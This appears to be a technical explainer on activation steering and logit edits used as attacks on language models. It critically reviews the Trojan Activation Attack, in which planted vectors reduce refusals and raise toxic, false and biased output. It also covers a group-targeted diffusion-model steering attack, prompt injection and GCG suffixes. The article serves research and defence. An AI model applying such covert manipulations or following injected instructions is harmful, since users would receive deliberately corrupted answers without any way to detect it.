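# Activation steering and logit edits as attacks on language models

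## How a language model produces text, and where it can be altered

A large language model continues text by computing a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. One is drawn at random according to these probabilities and added to the text, and the process repeats. Most attempts to push a model toward a chosen answer change the input text, but activation steering and logit edits leave it unchanged. Activation steering adds a list of numbers to the model's internal calculations as it runs, while a logit edit changes the scores of the candidate words just before the draw. Researchers developed both methods for benign purposes, such as making a model more polite or less toxic, but the same operations can be used to make it give a false answer, favour a group or recommend a brand. Whether either method is a practical attack depends largely on who can access the relevant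 part of the system.

### From prompt to next token

A language model processes text in chunks called tokens. OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* gives four characters of English per token as a rule of thumb and splits "ChatGPT is great!" into six tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what happens there as a series of additions. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part gathers information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part works on one token position at a time. Neither overwrites what it finds. Each computes a vector and adds it to a running total:

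x → x + (attention output) → x + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. The list of numbers the model holds for a token at a given layer is that token's activation, which can have from hundreds of entries in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues analyzed in detail only toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts, but large models share the additive design. Steering works because whatever one layer writes into the stream stays there for all later layers to read, unless one of them removes it. Nothing in the stream marks where a vector came from, so if someone adds one from outside between two layers, the rest of the model processes it as if an earlier layer had produced it.

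After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into one raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. In the notation of *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), the logit of a token w is the product of two vectors:

z(w) = x · U(w)

Here x is the last state of the residual stream and U(w) is the token's output vector, its own column in a large table of learned numbers, the unembedding matrix. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

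P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), where the sum runs over all tokens v

Suppose the vocabulary held only "tea", "coffee" and "water", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change these percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. The sampler draws a token, and the model appends it to the text it uses as input for the next step. A small shift early in an answer can therefore change the rest of it.

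The formula for z(w) leaves out a normalising step. Modern models rescale the vector before each part of a layer uses it, and once more before the unembedding. One common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, only rescales. A reader can follow a token through the model without this step, but needs it to understand the effect of a steering vector.

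### Where a change can enter

The prompt is the earliest point where the process can be altered. Besides the user's text, it usually includes hidden instructions from whoever runs the service, and often documents or web pages that other software has added. The next point is the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Further training or direct editing can alter them, and the change lasts until someone replaces the file. Activations exist only while the model computes, so altering them requires code that runs alongside it. The logits can be changed after the last layer produces them and before the next token is drawn. Finally, any program that handles the finished text can rewrite it without using any information about the model. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) adds a point between the prompt and the activations: the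 vectors that represent the input tokens, which an engineer can set to values no typed text would produce.

The serving stack is the software and hardware between a model's stored weights and the text a user sees. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, argues that an evaluator who tests a commercial service is testing the whole stack, and that the served distribution (the token probabilities from which users' text is drawn) need not be the model's own. Camargo also compares the points of entry by the resources they use and the traces they leave. A hidden prompt takes up room in the model's context and may leak if a user gets the model to repeat it. Activation and logit changes use no context, leave no text behind and add low to moderate computing overhead. These ratings are qualitative judgements, not measurements. Because activation and logit changes don't alter the weights,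 comparing the weights file with a trusted copy would show no difference.

### Steering vectors

Making a steering vector takes two sets of examples. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, took 500 generated responses that displayed a trait such as joy or evil, and 500 that displayed its opposite or came from an empty prompt. They ran the target model over both sets, recorded the residual stream at one layer and averaged. The steering vector is the difference of the two means:

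v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Activations share a large common offset, which hides the trait unless subtracting the second mean cancels it. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. When they used only the first mean, their vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, all pointed most strongly toward the same tokens, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the mean over ordinary training text, the fantasy vector pointed toward "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

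To steer, one adds the vector to the activation h at the chosen layer during generation:

h' = h + c·v

The number c is the steering strength. The addition can apply at every token position or only at some.

Turner and colleagues introduced the simplest form, Activation Addition, which needs one pair of prompts instead of two datasets. Subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" gave a vector that turned the continuation of "I hate you because" into a declaration of love. A wedding vector added at the best layer of GPT-2 XL raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent. Their stated aims were to control topic and sentiment and to reduce toxic text. Activation Addition lowered the average toxicity score of Meta's OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112, but it also made the text less fluent, raising a measure of disfluency from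 8.9 to 13.8.

Steering code usually uses a forward hook, a function that runs each time a chosen part of the model has computed its output. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, any value the hook returns replaces that output, according to the documentation for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*. That function attaches a hook to every part of a model at once and is intended only for debugging and profiling; steering code normally attaches hooks to particular layers. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of a speech model, prints the code used in the study, in which the hook simply adds an array to the output. The array has a row for each request in the batch, and a row of zeros leaves its request unsteered. The same copy of the model can therefore process steered and unsteered requests together, and an attacker could in principle use this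 to target some people and spare others.

Steering strengths from different experiments are hard to compare without knowing the length of the vector each one multiplies. The speech-model code scales the vector to unit length, then multiplies it by the typical size of activations at that layer, by a factor that shrinks toward the final layers, and by a strength that defaults to 0.3. Turner and colleagues typically used raw multipliers below 15, Jorgensen and colleagues used 60 in one experiment, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues went up to 200.

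The effect of steering strength, c, on the output is clearer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the main effects for an idealised model, in which each concept has a separate set of words, and then checked them on eleven real models. As c rises, the share of outputs showing the target concept increases along an S-shaped curve, with occasional drops where punctuation replaces the concept words. The probability of most individual target tokens rises to a peak and then falls as a few tokens come to dominate. The model's general prediction error grows roughly with the square of c near zero, so weak steering increases it only slightly, while strong steering increases it a good deal.

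When the added vector v is very large, normalisation leaves only its direction, and the logits approach values that don't depend on the prompt. The model then produces words associated with v. This is one way to get an invalid output, which is a reply too damaged to answer the question in the required form. An attacker who wants believable false answers has to use a much smaller vector.

### Logit edits

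A logit edit works one step later. Camargo writes the general form as

z'(w) = z(w) + λ·s(w)

where s gives every token a score, positive for tokens to favour and negative for tokens to suppress, and λ sets the strength. Putting z' into the softmax gives

P'(w) = exp(z(w))·exp(λ·s(w)) / Σ exp(z(v))·exp(λ·s(v))

Since exp(z(w)) is the original probability P(w) times a constant that is the same for every token, the constant cancels, and what remains is

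P'(w) ∝ P(w)·exp(λ·s(w))

The edit multiplies each token's old probability by a factor and then rescales the results to sum to one. If only one token gets a bonus of λ, its odds against the others are multiplied by exp(λ). In the three-drink example, adding 1 to the logit of "coffee" makes it as likely as "tea", at 47 percent each.

OpenAI offers programmers a form of this edit through its logit_bias setting, which accepts a number from −100 to 100 for each listed token. According to OpenAI's technical reference, the service adds that number to the token's logit before sampling. An OpenAI help page describes a microwave recipe site where a bias of 1 often failed to produce the word "microwave", 10 produced it too often, and 5 worked. The usable range is narrow because a token's probability depends exponentially on its logit. If a token starts at one chance in a thousand, a bias of 1 raises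 it to about 0.3 percent, 5 to about 13 percent and 10 to about 96 percent. The same page shows that "time" with and without a space in front are different tokens, so anyone who edits logits to promote or suppress a word has to cover all its variants.

Commercial services also routinely make additive edits. To curb repetition, OpenAI offers a frequency penalty, which subtracts from a token's logit in proportion to how often the token has already appeared, and a presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount if the token has appeared at all. Watermarking schemes also add to logits, favouring a secret pattern of tokens so that software can later recognise machine-written text.

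The score s can also depend on the text so far, which makes the method much more powerful than a fixed list of favoured words. Camargo shows that if λ·s(w) equals the logarithm of Q(w)/P(w), the served distribution becomes exactly Q, for any Q that uses only tokens to which the model gives nonzero probability. The formula does not help with the hard part, which is knowing which Q would produce a fluent and misleading paragraph.

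Early work on controlled decoding computed s in several ways. GeDi uses a second language model, conditioned on the desired kind of text, to reweight the candidates. DExperts adds the difference between the logits of an "expert" model and an "anti-expert", for example one trained on clean text and one on toxic text. FUDGE predicts from the partial sentence whether the finished one will have the desired property. All three date from around 2021. The slightly older Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) instead changes the model's activations, using a separate classifier to push them toward text with the chosen attribute. These methods were designed to reduce toxicity and control style or topic.

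More recent work does not need the helper models. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) used token counts to find which tokens are characteristic of a style, such as elementary-level English, and added a constant to the logits of the most characteristic ones. They restricted the edit to tokens the model already ranked as likely, which protects fluency. When they had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite texts to a given reading level, a judging model rated 84.5 percent of the results as being at the right level, against 37.1 percent when they only asked for that level in the prompt. A constant of 1.5 worked best, which multiplies a token's odds by about 4.5. The comparison overstates the advantage of the logit edit, because they used models without instruction training, which follow requests poorly, but it does show that word counts and one constant are enough to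 change the character of a text.

### When a steering vector is a logit edit

At the last layer the two methods nearly coincide. Leave out the final normalisation and add c·v to the last state of the residual stream. The logit of token w becomes

z'(w) = (x + c·v) · U(w) = z(w) + c·(v · U(w))

This is a logit edit with λ = c and s(w) = v · U(w). Each token's logit changes by an amount that depends on how well its output vector aligns with v and is the same for every prompt. Some logit edits cannot be reproduced by any choice of v, because a logit edit can assign independent scores to tens of thousands of tokens, while v has only a few thousand entries.

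Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) observed this behaviour in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They used reinforcement learning, instead of averaging, to find vectors that improved two models at mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector aligned most closely with the token "To", and its main effect was to make answers begin with that word. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave the unsteered model about three quarters of the gain in accuracy. The vector was added at every position but mattered mostly at the first, where "To" was already a plausible choice. This is expected from the formula for P', since a multiplier has little effect on a token whose probability is close to zero.

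Earlier in the stack the equivalence breaks down. Later layers react to the added vector, and their reactions enter the stream too. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits as

z'(w) = LN(h + c·v + R(c)) · U(w)

with LN for the normalisation and R(c) for everything the later layers do differently because of v, together with what they would have added anyway. That term depends on the prompt. So does the normalisation, which divides by the size of the whole sum. Sinii and colleagues found that the shift caused by an early vector still pointed in a fairly consistent direction one layer on, then drifted, and ended up nearly at right angles to the vectors they had trained for the later layers. Even one layer before the end, most of the effect in the Qwen model ran through the final feed-forward part. Trained vectors may differ from averaged ones in such details. The practical difference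 applies to both, however: an early vector can promote an idea, and the model finds words that suit the question, while a last-layer vector can only promote words.

### Attacks through the prompt

Prompt attacks, by contrast, work only through the text the model reads. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the model should treat as data. For example, a web page might contain a hidden line telling AI assistants to recommend a certain product, and an assistant that reads the page while answering a shopper may follow the instruction. The attacker needs no account with the service and no contact with the user.

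A more technical kind of prompt attack appends an optimised suffix to the request. Andy Zou and colleagues published the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in 2023. It repeatedly swaps tokens in the suffix, guided by the model's gradients, to make a chosen opening of the reply more likely. The result often looks like gibberish. The search requires some model's weights, but anyone can send the finished suffix to other models as ordinary text, and it sometimes works on them too. How much an attacker gains from deeper access depends partly on whether a prompt can produce the same internal states as a steering vector.

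### Who can reach which point

White-box access lets someone read or change a model's weights or activations. Black-box access lets them only send inputs and read outputs. The cases involve five kinds of people, whose levels of access differ greatly.

| Who | What they can normally change |
|---|---|
| User of a chat service | Their own messages and the files they upload |
| API customer (a business or programmer who builds on someone else's model) | The whole prompt, including hidden instructions; logits, where the service offers a bias setting; the finished text, before their own users see it |
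| Operator (whoever runs the model) | Everything from prompt to finished text |
| Supplier of a component | Whatever the component handles: weights, a steering vector, a logit plug-in |
| Intruder | Whatever the compromised account or machine can reach |

An API customer has black-box access to the model, except for the bias setting. That exception has narrowed. According to a July 2025 copy of Microsoft's documentation, reasoning models on the company's cloud service do not support logit_bias. Where the setting does work, it exposes the customer's own users, who see neither the hidden instructions nor the bias.

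Operators can edit logits through a supported feature of vLLM, a popular program that serves open-weight models. Its manual page *Custom Logits Processors* explains how to write code that receives the logits at each step and returns changed ones. The code can act on some requests and ignore others. It can't be added while the server is running, which rules out one easy form of tampering. But at start-up vLLM automatically loads every such plug-in declared by an installed software package, so a supplier who gets a package installed doesn't need the operator to switch the plug-in on.

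## The Trojan Activation Attack: a planted vector that degrades a model's answers

*Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2024) gave the first full account of activation steering as an attack. Wang and Shu added steering vectors to two open chat models and measured whether the answers became less truthful, more toxic, less even in tone toward different groups, and less likely to refuse harmful requests. Wang had posted an earlier version, *Backdoor Activation Attack*, in November 2023. Shortly before that, Nina Rimsky had used steering vectors for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) in a blog post that Wang and Shu cite. Their paper added a description of who might carry out such an attack and why, an automatic way to choose the layer, and tests on four public benchmarks.

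The attack targeted Meta's Llama 2 and a chat model called Vicuna 1.5, both from 2023, mostly in versions with 7 billion parameters. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the results are better evidence of how such an attack works than of how a model released in 2026 would respond to one.

### The attacker's position

Wang and Shu assume an attacker who has white-box access to an open model but can't afford to fine-tune it, which would mean training it further on chosen examples. The attacker wants a method that works whatever the user types. The attacker adds a vector and then offers the altered model through a web API, an application or a model-sharing site. A business that builds on the model would pass the degraded answers on to its customers.

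The vector in this attack acts on every prompt, whereas the words "trojan" and "backdoor" usually refer to an attack that stays dormant until a secret word or phrase appears in the input.

The assumption about cost is questionable. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of planting harmful behaviour in open models, and reran Wang and Shu's attack with the original code. For some of the other attacks they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. With only 100 poisoned examples, three of these attacks drew out harmful responses 81 to 86 percent of the time. Li and colleagues rated data poisoning high for practicality and activation attacks low. Someone who controls the server that runs the model can also rewrite its answers without steering.

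### From a teacher model to a vector

The attack needs examples of bad answers, which Wang and Shu get from a "teacher", usually a model without safety training. For Llama 2 Chat, a suitable teacher is plain Llama 2, before Meta trained it to behave as an assistant. They record activations for the normal answers (a₊) and the bad ones (a₋). The steering vector is again a difference of averages, in this case the normal average minus the bad one. It therefore points toward good behaviour, so an attacker adds it with a negative steering strength. Li and colleagues, for example, tried strengths from −3.5 to −0.5.

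The procedure can work if the teacher model writes the bad answer and the target model processes both answers, as Wang and Shu's diagram suggests. Their text instead describes recording activations from both models, but models of different sizes have activations of different lengths, which can't be subtracted from each other.

To choose a layer, Wang and Shu look for the one where the two sets of activations differ most. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average, m:

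D(a₊, a₋) = ½ KL(a₊ ‖ m) + ½ KL(a₋ ‖ m), with m = ½ (a₊ + a₋)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. D is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Activations can be negative and don't sum to one, so they need converting into probabilities first, a step the printed formula leaves out. Wang and Shu search only the middle layers because early layers mostly carry simple features such as parts of speech. A plot of Llama 2's activations gives some support for this. The activations for refusals and compliant answers overlap at layer 7 but form separate clusters at layer 10.

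Wang and Shu choose the steering strength by trial and error. They set limits by hand, try values between them and keep the one that best balances effect and fluency. They judge fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict the text well and usually high when the text is garbled. Li and colleagues found no strength that worked best across models and tasks, and reported that searching for one took significant computing resources. Calculating the vector takes little computation, but tuning its strength adds to the total.

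Wang and Shu tested the attack with two kinds of prompt. A freeform prompt asks the model to respond directly. A choice prompt shows the model a good and a bad answer, labelled A and B, and asks it to choose. They expected the choice format to give cleaner vectors because it concentrates the difference between the answers into a single token. But ordinary users don't show the model a bad answer, so the freeform results are closer to real use.

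### False answers and empty ones

The truthfulness test used all 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. An answer such as "I have no comment" can count as true because it contains no false claim, but it isn't informative. The table gives percentages before and after the attack.

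| Model and prompt | True and informative | True | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, freeform | 65.5 → 55.3 | 89.8 → 82.6 | 73.9 → 69.9 |
| Llama 2, choice | 65.1 → 54.1 | 91.8 → 79.3 | 72.1 → 71.5 |
| Vicuna, freeform | 29.4 → 25.2 | 79.6 → 66.6 | 46.6 → 41.6 |
| Vicuna, choice | 25.2 → 7.8 | 64.6 → 99.3 | 55.2 → 8.0 |

Wang and Shu report that the share of answers that were both true and informative fell by an average of 10.68 percentage points. They count Vicuna with choice prompts as the attack's best result because this share fell by 17.4 points. But the share of false answers also fell, from about 35 percent to less than 1 percent, while more than nine in ten answers became uninformative. This result would suit an attacker who wanted to make the model useless, but not one who wanted it to spread falsehoods.

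In the other three cases, the share of false answers rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. For Llama 2 with freeform prompts, it rose from about 10 to 17 percent. The effect is real but modest, and most answers stayed true. The main results compare only clean and steered models, so they don't show whether steering pushed the models toward falsehood or generally damaged their ability to answer.

The combined score fell by between 10 and 12 points in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so model size seems to have made little difference. Wang and Shu say the average fall is similar to the gap between the 70B and 13B models, which they score at 50.18 and 41.86 percent. Their clean 7B model scored higher than either, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

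### Toxicity as a count of refusals

To test toxicity, Wang and Shu used 700 prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about 13 minority groups. They classified the replies with HateBERT, a language model trained to recognise abuse, and counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I apologize". With freeform prompts, the attack reduced Llama 2's refusals from 97.3 to 17 percent and raised its toxic replies from 2.7 to 83 percent. Vicuna's toxic replies rose from 35.3 to 94.4 percent with freeform prompts, but only from 12.9 to 20.6 percent with choice prompts.

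In the freeform test of Llama 2, the refusal and toxicity percentages add up to 100 before and after the attack, because HateBERT labelled every reply that wasn't a refusal as toxic. In the other cases the sum is at least 96. The toxicity score therefore adds very little information to the refusal count, and it doesn't show how hateful the replies were.

Wang and Shu also found that the share of toxic replies from the steered Llama 2 varied by group, from 62 percent for prompts about Latinos to 100 percent for prompts about Asian or Jewish people. They suggest that imbalanced training data left the model less robust for some groups. But the group rates changed when Li and colleagues reran the attack, to 100 percent for Latinos and 78 percent for Jewish people, even though the overall rate for Llama 2 was almost the same, at 82.9 percent. Each group had only about 50 prompts, so the ranking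 probably depends on details of the particular run.

### Uneven sentiment toward groups

Of the four tests, BOLD comes closest to measuring biased content. The model has to continue the openings of English Wikipedia sentences about people and ideas in five areas: race, gender, religion, political ideology and profession. Wang and Shu sampled 120 prompts from each area. A program called VADER scored the continuations from −1 (negative) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (positive). The bad examples came from Falcon-7B, another open model.

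The average for Llama 2 fell from 0.669 to 0.232 with freeform prompts, and Vicuna's fell from 0.331 to 0.168. With choice prompts, however, the average hardly moved for Llama 2 (0.693 to 0.684), and for Vicuna it rose, from 0.074 to 0.149. A lower average isn't bias if it falls equally for everyone, so the results for individual groups matter more. These are some of the freeform scores:

| Subject of the prompts | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
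|---|---|---|
| Judaism | 0.751 → −0.038 | 0.332 → 0.173 |
| Christianity | 0.786 → 0.147 | 0.593 → 0.239 |
| Islam | 0.887 → 0.262 | 0.447 → 0.200 |
| Buddhism | 0.845 → 0.049 | 0.373 → 0.064 |
| Sikhism | 0.958 → 0.368 | 0.239 → 0.260 |
| Left-wing politics | 0.294 → −0.516 | 0.366 → 0.131 |
| Right-wing politics | 0.550 → 0.046 | 0.465 → 0.250 |
| Communism | 0.436 → −0.328 | 0.277 → −0.076 |
| Capitalism | 0.949 → 0.807 | 0.632 → 0.118 |
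| American actors | 0.689 → 0.026 | 0.134 → 0.117 |
| American actresses | 0.654 → 0.119 | 0.095 → 0.296 |

In Llama 2, the attack roughly doubled the gap between the highest and lowest scores for religions, from 0.21 to 0.41, and the gap between right-wing and left-wing politics, from 0.26 to 0.56. Answers about capitalism kept most of their positive tone, while answers about communism went from positive to negative. Someone who read a series of these answers could get a biased impression, even though no prompt asked for bias.

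In Vicuna, by contrast, the spread between religions narrowed from 0.35 to 0.20, and the gap between capitalism and communism also narrowed. On gender, both models shifted in favour of actresses, Llama 2 slightly and Vicuna more. Wang and Shu write that sentiment toward actresses rose and illustrate this with a chart they attribute to Llama 2, but their table shows a rise only for Vicuna.

The group figures are uncertain for several reasons. The political prompts cover twelve ideologies, with an average of ten prompts each, and the tables give no margins of error. VADER relies on a list of positive and negative words, so it measures tone and can miss what a sentence claims. For example, the clean Llama 2 scored 0.491 on prompts about fascism, which is unlikely to mean that it approved of fascism. The clean Vicuna refused 46.6 percent of the BOLD prompts and the steered one refused none, so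 some of its change in tone may come from giving answers instead of apologies.

The rerun by Li and colleagues doesn't test whether the gaps in sentiment recur, because its "bias" success rate appears to count all replies that weren't refusals. For Vicuna with choice prompts, the rate rose from 14.3 to 34.6 percent, close to 100 minus Wang and Shu's refusal rates. For the Llama models, it was already near 90 percent or above without any attack.

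Wang and Shu also did not choose which group would suffer. Their vector captured a general difference between two kinds of answer, and the uneven effects were a by-product. This is enough to make a model less fair, but an attacker with a political or commercial aim would want to choose the direction of the bias. A later attack on image-generating diffusion models uses the same threat model and lets the attacker choose the group.

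### Refusals, and the comparison with prompt attacks

The fourth test used AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests, and measured the percentage of replies that contained a refusal phrase. With freeform prompts, the vector reduced refusals from 75.6 to 48.3 percent in Llama 2 and from 81.9 to 1.7 percent in Vicuna. With choice prompts, refusals fell from 76 to 23.1 percent in Llama 2 and from 95.6 to 54.4 percent in Vicuna.

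Wang and Shu compared their freeform results with three prompt attacks. PEZ and AutoPrompt are older methods that automatically search for useful prompt tokens, and GCG is the suffix search introduced earlier. The table shows the percentage of requests the model still refused, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 99 | 97 |
| AutoPrompt | 65 | 4 |
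| GCG | 16 | 2 |
| Steering vector | 48.27 | 1.73 |

On Llama 2, GCG was clearly stronger. Wang and Shu suspect that their harmful examples were so far from the model's normal answers that the resulting vector steered poorly, but they did not test this. The vector's apparent lead on Vicuna is 0.27 points, or little more than one reply in 500.

Even that small lead does not come from a like-for-like comparison. Wang and Shu took the prompt attacks' success rates from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023), where Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, and subtracted them from 100 instead of running the attacks themselves. Zou and colleagues counted a success when the model made a reasonable attempt at the harmful task, which sometimes required human judgement, whereas Wang and Shu counted any reply without a refusal phrase, so an incoherent reply could count as a success for the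 vector.

The tests also differed in difficulty. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on others not used in the search. Wang and Shu describe averaging their vector over the prompts in the dataset, and they tuned its strength by its measured effect. This gives the vector an advantage if the same prompts were used in the final test. Among the borrowed results, the 4 percent for AutoPrompt on Vicuna matches the requests used in optimisation, whereas the other figures match the held-out ones. The held-out figure for AutoPrompt would have been 2 percent, the same as for GCG.

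A steering vector also requires access to the model's activations, while adversarial suffixes can work without it. Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes per request on commercial models whose weights they could not see. At least one suffix worked on 86.6 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9 percent of those to GPT-4, but on only 2.1 percent of those to Claude 2. Wang and Shu's comparison also covers only refusals. They did not try prompt attacks on TruthfulQA or BOLD, so it doesn't show which method is better at producing false or biased answers.

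Counting refusal phrases is a weak way to measure an attack's success. Wang and Shu noticed that Llama 2 often began toxic replies with a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI", and a phrase search can easily mistake such a reply for a refusal. A model can also decline in words that aren't on the list. Li and colleagues recorded a success rate of 68 percent for harmful requests to an unsteered Llama 3 8B, a model with safety training. Elsewhere in the same paper, the unsteered model has a rate of 32 to 34 percent on requests from the same dataset, so the choice of measurement evidently affects the success rate as much as some of the attacks do.

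Li and colleagues' rerun closely matched the original result for Llama 2 7B, where 51 percent of freeform requests got past the refusal check. For Vicuna, the rerun gave 70 percent instead of 98. In two models that Wang and Shu had not attacked with these requests, the vector did not raise success on freeform prompts, which went from 28.3 to 25.4 percent in Llama 2 13B and from 68.3 to 67.7 percent in Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack fails against more capable models. But in their own tests with choice prompts, which already include the harmful answer, success on Llama 2 13B rose from 25 to 98 percent.

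A steered model may comply with a harmful request but answer it poorly. When Wang and Shu asked a steered model for a program to write spam emails, it produced code they describe as clearly poor. They suspect that the vector itself lowers the quality of the output. This damage may be avoidable, since *Steering in the Shadows*, a later study of several open models, reports large shifts in hallucination, flattery and sentiment while the text stayed coherent. Its attack exploits a region of the residual stream where small changes grow as the model continues writing, so it can use a less disruptive change.

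### How long the vector takes to make

Wang and Shu present speed as a main advantage over GCG, which they say takes about three hours to find a suffix for a single prompt. But their paper gives inconsistent times for generating vectors. The text gives about an hour and a half for a 7B model and nearly 75 hours for a 70B model, while the table gives about four and a half minutes and an hour and three quarters. These differences are too large to be rounding, and the text and table differ by a different factor for each model, so a simple unit error doesn't explain them either.

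The method is very fast if the table is right, but takes more than three days of computing for the larger model if the text is right. Either way, the attacker computes the vector once and can then reuse it on every prompt. But the three hours for GCG is a poor benchmark, because the suffix in the comparison above also worked on many requests that weren't used in the search.

### Later evidence on steering and safety

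More recent work supports the finding that steering can weaken a model's safety training. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examined six models from three families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a vector meant to increase "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4 to 42 percent. Combining it with simple prompt attacks raised the rate to 80 percent. Across the study, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percent or lowered it by up to 50 percent, depending on the behaviour the vector promoted.

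Vectors made for harmless purposes can also make prompt attacks more effective. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found this with a vector that makes a model comply more readily and with one that makes it answer in JSON, a structured data format. The success rate of one automated attack rose from 20 percent to 34 percent with the compliance vector and to 26 percent with the JSON vector. The test had 50 questions, so the second increase amounts to three extra successes. Still, these results fit with Wang and Shu's and suggest that an attacker could gain more by combining a vector with a prompt attack than by using either alone.

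### Concealment and the two countermeasures

Wang and Shu argue that their attack is stealthier than a prompt attack because it leaves no altered prompt to hide from the user. Filters that inspect prompts would find nothing, and a user who reread the conversation would find their prompts unchanged. But users of a commercial service don't normally see its hidden instructions either, so the attack's advantage over a malicious hidden prompt is smaller than they suggest.

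The attack's effect on the model's answers is also much easier to notice than the planted vector. Since the vector acts on every prompt, a buyer who tried a few dozen questions from ToxiGen would notice a jump in toxic replies from 3 to 83 percent. A modest rise in false answers or a change in tone toward one religion would be harder to spot, especially without the clean model for comparison. Wang and Shu argue from the attack's design that it is stealthy, but their four tests don't measure whether anyone would detect it.

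They briefly propose two defences but test neither. One is a checker that confirms that a deployed model is clean and comes with no additional files. This could catch a vector stored beside the weights if someone trustworthy can inspect the machine, but a customer who reaches the model only through an API cannot do this. Looking for extra files would also not be enough, because Yin, Han and colleagues built a steering effect into the weights themselves in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*. Checking the weights against a trusted copy would still reveal such a change.

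They also propose building models in which an added vector disrupts the calculation and produces no meaningful output. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) tried a related approach, training models on deliberately disturbed activations so that they would keep behaving safely. This made the models more robust while preserving their general performance. This training could help an operator whose model might be attacked, but it offers less protection in Wang and Shu's scenario, where the attacker chooses which open model to alter and can pick one without the extra training.

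## Steering a model toward one demographic group during generation

The Trojan Activation Attack applied one steering strength to every prompt, and its attackers didn't choose which group came off worse. In *Noise Out, Bias In*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) picked a group in advance and steered a diffusion language model toward naming it in answers to questions that gave no grounds for naming anyone. A small program tracked how likely the wanted answer was becoming and adjusted the steering strength during generation. This was possible because diffusion language models, unlike the models described so far, don't write from left to right.

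### How a masked diffusion model writes

The attack mainly targeted LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA and reported that it performs about as well as Llama 3 8B on standard tests. During training, LLaDA learns to predict randomly hidden tokens from the ones still visible. To answer a prompt, it starts with a response made entirely of placeholder mask tokens and predicts all of them in one pass. The sampler, the program that turns predictions into text, keeps the predictions with the highest probability and masks the rest again. These steps repeat, with the kept tokens visible to the model, until no masks remain. Each position can read both earlier and later positions, but the network is still a transformer, so it has a residual stream that an attacker can steer in the usual way.

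*Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2026) calls a prediction provisional until the sampler commits it, or makes it permanent. In normal use, a left-to-right model computes the probabilities for a position once and then draws the token. A diffusion model may recompute them many times before committing the token. If the reply begins with an answer letter, anyone who can read those probabilities can see which answer is currently most likely while it can still change. Some newer samplers can mask even a committed token again, which would give the answer more time to change.

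Companies already sell diffusion language models. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, an October 2026 announcement, describes early customers using its Mercury 3 model for customer support, tutoring and search. The main attraction is speed, which may also hinder this attack. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes an open-weight model that refines blocks of 256 tokens and produces about 20 tokens per pass, so a full block takes roughly 13 passes. LLaDA committed one token per pass in the attack, so an attacker would probably get fewer readings of each answer from a faster model.

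### The attacker's position

Hashmi and colleagues assume that a provider runs a diffusion model behind an API and that the attacker controls one compromised component of the serving stack. This component can attach forward hooks, which let it read activations and add vectors of limited size. It can also read the token probabilities, which the sampler already computes to decide what to keep. It can't read the weights or train the model, and the attack changes neither the weights nor the prompt.

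The attacker also needs to know which answer option in each question names the target group. In the experiments, the controller received that option's letter from the benchmark's annotations. Real questions have no such labels, so an attacker would need extra software to recognise suitable questions and find the right letter.

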